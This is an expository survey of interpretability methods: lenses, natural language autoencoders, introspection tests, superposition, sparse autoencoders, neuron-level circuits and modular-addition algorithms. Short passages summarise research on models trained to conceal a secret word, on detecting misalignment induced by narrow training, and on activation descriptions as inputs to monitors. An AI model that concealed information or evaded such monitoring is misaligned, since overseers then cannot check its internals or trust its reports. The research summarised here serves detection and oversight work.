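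Noise can also come from particular positions in the text. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) proposes averaging only the pairs of positions with the largest slopes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. This lens groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and learns how much weight to give it, which mostly means discarding the bad groups. It also includes the R-lens changes and found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens.

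The choice of test affects which lens looks best. A self-described beginner's experiment, *J-Lens*, found that the J-lens predicted the next token worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues report the same result in Sonnet 4.5 but consider it a strength, because a good predictor of the output may hide the steps that lead to it. The GPT-2 experiment also found the J-lens worse at predicting the next few tokens, which counts more against a method meant to capture what a model might say later. The experiment did not test whether either lens finds known intermediate steps.

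### Models that describe activations in sentences

A language model can describe an activation much more fully than a list of words can. Patchscopes, an early approach, copies an activation into a separate prompt that asks the model to describe it. LatentQA instead trains a model on activations paired with questions and answers. Activation oracles, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as LatentQA-trained models, take an activation and answer any question about it in ordinary language.

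Natural language autoencoders, which Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, need no correct answers. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation ĥ. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ, and that the usual score is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstructions capture.

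A good reconstruction score doesn't mean the sentences are true. The example network has only three different hidden states on inputs of 0 and 1, so any three distinct sentences would allow perfect reconstruction. "Both inputs are on" would work for (2, 1), but so would "it is raining", if the reconstructor had learned which state that sentence stood for. To keep the descriptions meaningful, developers first train both models on activations paired with Claude-written summaries of the preceding text. But a verbaliser that has learned to summarise the text could also produce a sensible description by guessing what a model would probably be representing at that point.

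*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that such a description can help a monitor only if it contains something the monitor couldn't get from the text. It also cites experiments in which descriptions reflected the verbaliser's own knowledge. This risk is greater when the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study, because they share tendencies and assumptions.

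Researchers therefore look for facts that are hard to get from the text alone. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested hidden attributes such as the native language of people who had written essays in English. Qwen3-8B, an open model, answered 32 wordings of the question using either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. This is good evidence that the descriptions added information the model did not report when given the text, but it doesn't show that the model uses the writer's native language for anything.

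*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. Describing how such a model's activations differed from the original model's revealed the word in most cases. The method did less well at detecting broad misalignment caused by narrow training. There it outperformed a test without access to the model's internals, but not the best existing methods.

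When two techniques disagree, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI investigator either J-lens lists or autoencoder descriptions and asked it to assess 18 claims about what a model had represented. The investigator did about equally well with either on four of six transcripts. In another, the model answered an English message in Russian. According to the descriptions, the model had represented the user as Russian before any Russian cue appeared, but the J-lens showed nothing Russian that early. The investigator using the J-lens lost marks for this, but the benchmark's correct answers came from an earlier study that used the descriptions, so either the J-lens may have missed something or the descriptions may have been wrong.

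### Asking the model itself

Researchers can also ask a model directly about its internal state. To check its answer, they need to know the state independently, for example by creating it themselves. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that they might have implanted a thought, then started its reply for it with a claim to have detected one. With nothing implanted, its most likely answer was "elephant". The J-lens had already listed "elephant" while the model was reading the instructions, which suggests the answer was not a pure guess.

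The researchers then added the J-lens vector for another word, such as "lightning", to the activations on the user's message. The model named the added word in most trials, and the addition didn't make it say the word earlier in its reply. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best carried J-lens vectors between positions reduced the rate of such reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not. Such reports can therefore depend on the state they describe. But because the model's reply already claimed it had detected a thought, the experiment doesn't show how well the model can tell whether a thought is present.

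Reports of experience are harder to check, because nobody can implant a known experience. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the J-space, the model described its own processing in more mechanical, detached language. Its descriptions of other people's experiences and its short stories changed in the same way. The J-space evidently affects how the model writes about experience in general, so the result doesn't show whether the model's descriptions of its own experience are true.

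Even when a model's report of an intermediate result is accurate, its explanation of how it reached that result may be wrong. For example, a model may add two numbers in an unusual way but output a description of the carrying method taught in schools.

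## Neurons or learned features as the units of computation

To describe a network's logic, a researcher has to decide what its variables are. In the two-neuron network, each neuron has one clear meaning, so the neurons are the obvious variables. In a large network, a variable might instead be a direction that combines many neurons. Researchers began with neurons, and around 2023 most switched to directions that a second network learns. Some now argue for switching back to neurons.

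Researchers gave up on neurons as the units of computation because so many seemed polysemantic, like the unit in InceptionV1 that appeared to respond to both cats and cars. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, you can't tell from its activation which of them is present. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in small artificial networks.

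### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two numbers in which to store three features, each either off (0) or on (1). It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

v1 = (1, 0)

v2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

v3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activation h is the sum of the directions of the features that are on. A later layer reads a feature by calculating ReLU(v · h), where v is that feature's direction. Any two of the directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each feature that is on lowers v · h for the other two by 0.5, an unwanted effect called interference.

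| Features on | h | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is on, the ReLU removes the interference and all three readings are right. When two are on, their readings are half what they should be. When all three are on, they cancel, so no later layer can distinguish this from all three being off.

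The arrangement therefore works well only if features are rarely active together. If features are active independently of each other, two or more coincide on about 0.03% of inputs when each is active 1% of the time, but on half of all inputs when each is active half the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this makes rare features natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less with others.

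Larger spaces have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. In a space of d dimensions, the dot product of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. If k other features are active, their interference partly cancels and typically totals about √(k/d), which in 4,096 dimensions is 0.1 for 40 features and 0.5 for 1,000.

Superposition would explain why neurons look polysemantic. In the example, the first number in h changes with all three features, and the second is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. A layer could store just two features in its two numbers, along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both numbers would change with both features, but the features wouldn't interfere because their directions are at right angles. *Superposition is not just neuron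 polysemanticity* lists two further possibilities: the network may represent features nonlinearly, or it may build up its representations without using separate features at all.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are overlapping directions, a researcher needs a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. In the usual notation, x is the activation and f is the list of amounts of each dictionary entry:

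f = ReLU(W(enc) × (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W(dec) × f + b

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, the columns of W(dec) are the dictionary's directions, and b and c are biases. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f1 + f2 + … + fn)

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty for using many entries or large amounts of them. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Developers keep each direction at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking the amounts and lengthening the directions to match.

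The penalty favors some dictionaries over others. A dictionary that contains v1, v2 and v3 can rebuild any of the three features exactly, and so can one that contains the four directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). But to rebuild v2, the second dictionary needs 0.5 of one entry and 0.87 of another, a total of 1.37, while the first needs 1 of a single entry. The SAE therefore tends to learn the three directions the layer used, provided the features are seldom active at the same time.

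The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strong a feature is. When one feature has a strength of 1, the SAE minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which gives an estimate of f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the estimate is 0.9 instead of 1. Later designs use other activation functions or penalties to reduce this error.

### What SAEs found in language models

In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median SAE feature scored 12. Other researchers reported similar success with larger models that year.

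A year later, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet. One entry responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers raised its activation far above normal, the model mentioned the bridge in answers about other things. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that the large SAE studies of 2024 found abstract and multilingual concepts not tied to particular words.

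A feature has to do more than match a concept. Barez and colleagues expect that raising or suppressing a feature will also change the behaviour associated with its concept. The bridge entry passes this test, which is good evidence that its direction can influence the model. It doesn't show that the dictionary as a whole lists the variables the model computes with.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

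One way to test the whole dictionary is to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and run the remaining layers on it. If the SAE has captured everything those layers use, the model should predict text about as well as before.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs at a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits of SAE features means inserting SAEs at several layers, which could reduce performance further.

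The usual way of reporting results had made the damage look small. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.3 with the SAE and to 12 when the layer's output is set to zero. A paper could report that the SAE recovers 97% of the loss, since (12 − 2.3) / (12 − 2.0) = 0.97. But suppose also that no model can get below a loss of 1.7, and that the excess over this floor is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.15, a typical estimate. Doubling the excess from 0.3 to 0.6 is then equivalent to training the model with about a hundredth of the compute.

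In reply, Leo Gao agreed that the percentages are misleading, and Neel Nanda agreed with the main point but warned that converting a loss into computing power is difficult in practice. Nanda also thought SAEs could be useful despite their errors. That is reasonable if the goal is to find clues about a model, but what the SAE misses is a serious problem for anyone who wants the model's algorithm, because it may not be random noise. Researchers who trace circuits through SAE features often add an "error" node for whatever the SAE missed, and that node may contribute to the model's answer in ways the circuit doesn't explain.

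### Features that depend on the dictionary

The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. A small SAE might have one entry for punctuation, while a larger one has separate entries for commas, full stops and question marks. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes this "feature splitting" as replacing one broad entry with several narrower ones that hardly overlap. The penalty discourages overlap because overlapping entries would often be active together.

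A related problem is absorption. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "spider" as directions at right angles, and both are active whenever the text mentions a spider. Using both entries gives a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, but using a single entry that points halfway between them gives only √2, or about 1.41. The SAE may therefore learn a combined entry for spiders and stop using its "animal" entry when a spider appears. A researcher who sees the "animal" entry respond to dogs, cats and horses might not notice that it misses spiders.

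In this case the penalty makes the SAE learn entries that don't match the model's own variables. This can also happen with the three features in two dimensions. If features 1 and 2 often coincide, a fourth entry along (0.5, 0.87) reconstructs the pair with half the penalty, even though the layer has only three features.

Patrick Leask and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about real SAEs in their 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained another SAE on the dictionary entries, and it split an entry for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If entries can be divided like this, it isn't clear where to stop.

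Even with the dictionary's size fixed, two training runs can produce different features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 entries on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, keeping everything the same except for the SAEs' random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. The unshared features might still be real, since each run may have found a different part of a larger set. But a researcher who has only one dictionary can't tell which of its entries another run would have found. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) also note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs can give plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights.

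### Comparisons with ordinary probes

If SAE features were the model's variables, they should make it easier to detect what the model represents. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 113 classification datasets, training some classifiers on SAE features and others directly on the activations, with the same labels. They included conditions where good features should help most, such as few examples, wrong labels or a change in the kind of text. The classifiers trained on SAE features did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform sparse dictionaries.

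Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025. When it tested classifiers for harmful intent on prompts unlike their training data, linear probes did better than classifiers that used SAE features. The team then made SAEs a lower priority. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's broader move from ambitious reverse engineering towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

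These comparisons weaken the case for using SAEs as safety monitors more than the case for using them to explore. A probe requires labels, so someone must already know what to look for, while an SAE can be trained without them and can suggest properties nobody had considered. The comparisons are only indirect evidence about the model's own units, because a probe can detect a property that the model never uses.

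### Circuits made of neurons

An alternative is to return to the neurons, which are part of the model and so involve no reconstruction error. Each neuron also has its own nonlinear function, unlike a direction in the residual stream. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons missed this advantage because they measured the MLP's output, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons together, instead of the neurons' activations.

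Researchers compared circuits made from neurons with circuits made from MLP outputs in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 460,000 neurons. The model's task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". The researchers scored each component by how much it contributed to the model's preference for the right verb. They kept the highest scorers as the circuit and set every other component to its average value. The neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful MLP-output circuits.

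SAE features still did slightly better until the researchers changed how they scored components. They had been using integrated gradients, which average the slope over several steps between two inputs. The new method, RelP, makes the model linear around a single input by treating some of its parts as constants. For example, the model's activation function is SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z), and RelP holds sigmoid(z) at its value for that input. A component's score is the slope in this simplified model multiplied by the difference in the component's activation between the two inputs.

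With RelP, keeping only about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of it. Arora and colleagues ran these tests on the original model, so the results don't depend on the simplification being accurate. Neuron circuits were now about as small and faithful as SAE circuits, even though the SAE circuits could include an error node.

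This is good evidence that a small set of neurons controls one grammatical choice in four simple sentence patterns. It doesn't show whether a person could understand those 200 neurons, but it removes one of the main arguments for SAEs, that circuits of neurons would be hopelessly large.

The two approaches may also overlap. Transcoders resemble SAEs, but they learn to approximate an MLP's computation rather than reconstruct a set of activations. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", meaning that each closely matches a single neuron in the original MLP.

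In some networks, other units work better than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Principal components did better on two measures of how fully they reflect the network's function and were easier to interpret in a study with human participants.

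### How many jobs a neuron has

Cammarata's essay of October 2026 makes a much stronger claim, that a network's own neurons are its natural building blocks and that researchers were wrong to think otherwise. To follow the numbers, one needs to know how neurons work in current language models. Most use a version with two sets of input weights, g and u:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where a is its activation and w is a fixed direction. Because a can be positive or negative, the neuron can push the stream along w or in the opposite direction. Cammarata treats these two directions as "poles" and counts the functions of each separately.

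In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's team estimated that about 90% of poles have a single main job, although many of these also have smaller, related jobs. About 7% have two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. By comparison, a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

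It is hard to say how much of this change comes from better tools, newer models or looser standards. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on how weak an activation counts and on what is considered a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool had attributed some unrelated functions to this neuron, but closer inspection showed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

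Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts detecting new patterns that develop from those it already detected. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined two unrelated patterns.

Researchers can test this explanation against superposition. If a network combines features just because they rarely coincide, the features that share a neuron should often be unrelated. If Cammarata is right, they should be related, and snapshots from training should show the neuron spreading from one to the next. The snapshots are better evidence because people easily find links after the fact, as the annotators did for random directions in BERT.

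Image networks provide a second test. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 with a modernized architecture, in sizes spanning a 300-fold range. At the original size and with the same training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original InceptionV1. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, where larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds. Superposition would predict that the smaller versions save space by combining unrelated things in one neuron, but they did not. This is strong evidence about that family of image networks, but it may not carry over to language models, which have to store far more unrelated facts.

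### Predicting what a neuron will do

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

Their first finding is that most activations hardly matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and ablated the other 92.2%, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. Under the assumptions used above for SAEs, that rise, from 2.0 to 2.06, is equivalent to cutting the computing power about threefold. This is much less damage than a single SAE caused in 2024, but the comparison favours neurons, both because the ablation left the attention heads intact and because SAEs usually allow far fewer active entries.

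To find out what the strong activations do, they then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped the neuron's activations by these connections instead of by topic. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic, such as one that responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes.

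Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' behaviour. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers ablated the neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could repair. Text written using the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

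The 95% figure is the easiest of these to achieve, because random text is easy to rule out. A description of only "ships" would do well for the Titanic neuron. The 73% is more informative, but a wrong description can score even higher, as the example network shows. Suppose someone describes h1 as "at least one input is on" and simulates it as 1 when this is true and 0 otherwise. The description predicts perfectly whether h1 is active. Setting h1 to zero changes the four outputs from 0, 1, 1 and 0 to 0, 0, 0 and −2, a total squared error of 6. With the simulated values, the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and −1, an error of 1, so the simulation removes 83% of the error. But h1 counts how many inputs are on, so anyone who believed the description would misunderstand the network's algorithm.

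### Three older objections

Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic used the J-lens to read which words a neuron's output promotes, and answered three objections that had led researchers to abandon neurons as the units of computation.

The best-known objection to treating neurons as the units of computation is that one neuron responds to many unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, though a neuron could still contribute different concepts in different contexts. One of their neurons promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel, which shows why researchers disagree. It looks polysemantic if they study its inputs but has a single function if they study its output.

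Another objection is that a concept's representation seems to change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to relate. But when Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

The last objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But they consider the fact readable even though it is distributed, because the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to it.

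In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features had similarly done worse than trained classifiers in 2025. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods and required no training.

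A neuron that detects something well may still not be where the model represents it. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examines small sets of neurons that predict when a model will make up an answer. The predictions held up in new models and datasets. But in three experiments with Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated (|r| > 0.7) with neurons the method had not selected. Repeating the selection on resampled data also gave only moderately similar sets. The method could therefore easily have found different predictors.

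### A smaller share but a larger number

The 2.9% result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token to stay within that limit.

In all four families of models that don't use a mixture of experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about twenty times as many.

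| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share of active neurons supports the view that most neurons are idle at any moment. But the rising number of active neurons matters to anyone who wants to follow the computation, because it determines how many neurons they must consider for every token.

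inneratom-ai also questions the 7.8% figure itself. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested has an additional expert that processes every token, and they left it untouched. When the neurons in this shared expert are counted, their method keeps about 18% of active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%. These are still small shares, so the correction changes the size of the result more than its direction.

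Part of the neurons' apparent selectivity may also come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons responded to only a few distinct tokens among those the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method grouped the tokens instead. This suggests that much of the selectivity in those models comes from sorting the tokens. The same may not be true of the model in the original study, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

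### The texts behind a description

A description of a neuron depends on the texts used to write and test it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that this matters especially for safety, because the behaviour people most want to anticipate occurs in unusual situations. It calls for tests on nonsense, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It also suggests testing on patterns that the model has never seen and must learn from the prompt.

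The concern is realistic, since the apparent meaning of neuron 221 in BERT changed from one collection of text to another. Tests on ordinary text can only support the claim that a description works on ordinary text. A neuron's rare second function might never appear there, and the strong activations that Tigges and colleagues describe best may not be the ones that matter on an unusual prompt. testingthewaters proposes that any explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

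### Superposition in the residual stream

Neurons could be easy to read even if superposition is common elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not in its MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gain. Another is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.

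Llama 3.1 8B shows how great that need is. Its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another. Each of its roughly 460,000 neurons writes along its own direction. That is about 112 neurons per dimension, so the directions must overlap even if each neuron has a clear meaning. Linsefors also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If that result is right and the parts correspond to what the network computes, the MLPs don't need to fit several parts into one neuron.

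This position is compatible with most of the evidence on both sides. It would explain why Tigges and colleagues could describe neurons briefly, and why researchers who study the residual stream still find more features than dimensions. It differs from Cammarata's essay mainly on how widely the encouraging results apply.

### Describing neurons and understanding the computation

Several well-known researchers doubted that the essay changes much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Chris Potts of Stanford thought that the basic problems remain as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and wrote that the essay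 gives the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A complete list of neuron descriptions would give the network's variables but not the steps that use them. On a given prompt, a neuron labelled "Texas" might cause the model to answer "Austin", suppress that answer, or do nothing. To tell which, one has to know how the neuron's output affects later neurons and attention heads.

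The steps may be manageable when the question is narrow. About 200 neurons control the choice between "is" and "are" in the sentences that Arora and colleagues tested, while preserving the largest Gemma 3 model's predictions in general takes 286,000 neurons per token. An account of those 200 neurons would explain only the choice between the two verbs.

Overlap in the residual stream makes the steps of the computation harder to read, even when every unit is clear. If one neuron writes along w and a later one reads along u, the direct connection between them has strength u · w, which researchers call a virtual weight. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that some of these weights are by-products of the limited space. They call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.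 In the example of three features in two dimensions, a layer that reads feature 2 also has a connection of −0.5 to feature 1, although the task doesn't require one.

A researcher who read only the weights might therefore conclude that two neurons work together even though they are never active on the same text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers had already found many virtual weights between learned features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They suspected interference but couldn't confirm it in a model of that size, so Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, small enough to separate into the virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and outputs. They scored each weight by how strongly it affects the outputs and whether that effect helps or harms the model's predictions.

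## Complete accounts of small networks

Some networks are small enough for researchers to try to explain everything they do. Researchers usually choose a network trained on a task people already understand, such as modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Four hours after 10 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 4 = 2 (mod 12).

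### A transformer that adds by rotating

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. The network has four attention heads and 512 neurons, and its input is two numbers from 0 to 112 followed by an equals sign. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

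The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on unseen pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on them then rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Memorised answers would not help with unseen pairs, so the network must have learned a general method.

Nanda and colleagues found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. For a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/p and p is the modulus (here 113). The network represents this angle by its cosine and sine, then combines the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

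cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

A third identity turns these values into a score for each possible answer c:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) × sin(wc)

For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the score is 1, the highest possible.

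If p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4, neighbouring numbers are 72 degrees apart, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 2.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are so close together that an answer off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network avoids this problem by adding the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score −1.97.

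### Four lines of evidence

Nanda and colleagues supported this account in four ways:

1. The activations and output scores rise and fall regularly as the input numbers increase. The numbers' initial representations contain only six frequencies of any size, and the later parts of the network make significant use of five of them.
2. The weights that connect the neurons to the outputs consist almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the neurons' activations closely match the sine and cosine of w(a + b), as the identities require.
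3. Most individual neurons work with a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activation.
4. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increases the loss, while removing all the others reduces it by 70%.

The fourth result is especially persuasive because, if the formula merely resembled the network's method, keeping only the formula's frequencies should have made the answers worse.

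The account also helped to explain grokking. During training, the researchers measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 it gradually built the circular method, although its answers to unseen pairs were still poor. Those answers improved suddenly, but only once weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each training step, had removed the memorised answers.

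The account of one step remained approximate. The identities require multiplication, which a ReLU does not do directly, and the researchers had described the neurons with fitted formulas instead of deriving the multiplication from the weights. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues later treated the ReLU neurons as performing numerical integration, in which a sum of many terms approximates the area under a curve.

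### The pizza algorithm

The same task has other solutions. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They called the method above the "clock" and found it in an ordinary one-layer transformer. When they made the attention weights the same for every input, the network still learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, but used a different method, which they called the "pizza".

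The pizza method finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

In the example with p = 5, the midpoint between 3 and 4 is at 252 degrees, so the network has to double the angle to get 504. It can do this approximately because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The clock method instead needs multiplication, which attention can provide.

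The resulting score has an extra factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are:

score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Three pairs with the same answer show the difference, again with p = 5 and k = 1.

| Inputs | Right answer | Its clock score | Its pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.809 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.309 |

The farther apart the two numbers are on the circle, the closer their midpoint is to the centre and the weaker the score. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre and the method can't distinguish them. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one can be close together on another. The pizza network got 32.8% of answers right when Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, and 91.4% with three.

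The scores of the network with fixed attention varied with the distance between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. For each of the network's three main circles, that formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who knew only the clock method could therefore have explained three quarters of the variation with the wrong algorithm.

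Which method a network learns depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of fixed and ordinary attention and found a sharp change from the pizza method to the clock method as the share of ordinary attention increased. Wider networks needed a larger share before they switched, and some networks appeared to combine the two methods. Many learned neither. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not explain those methods.

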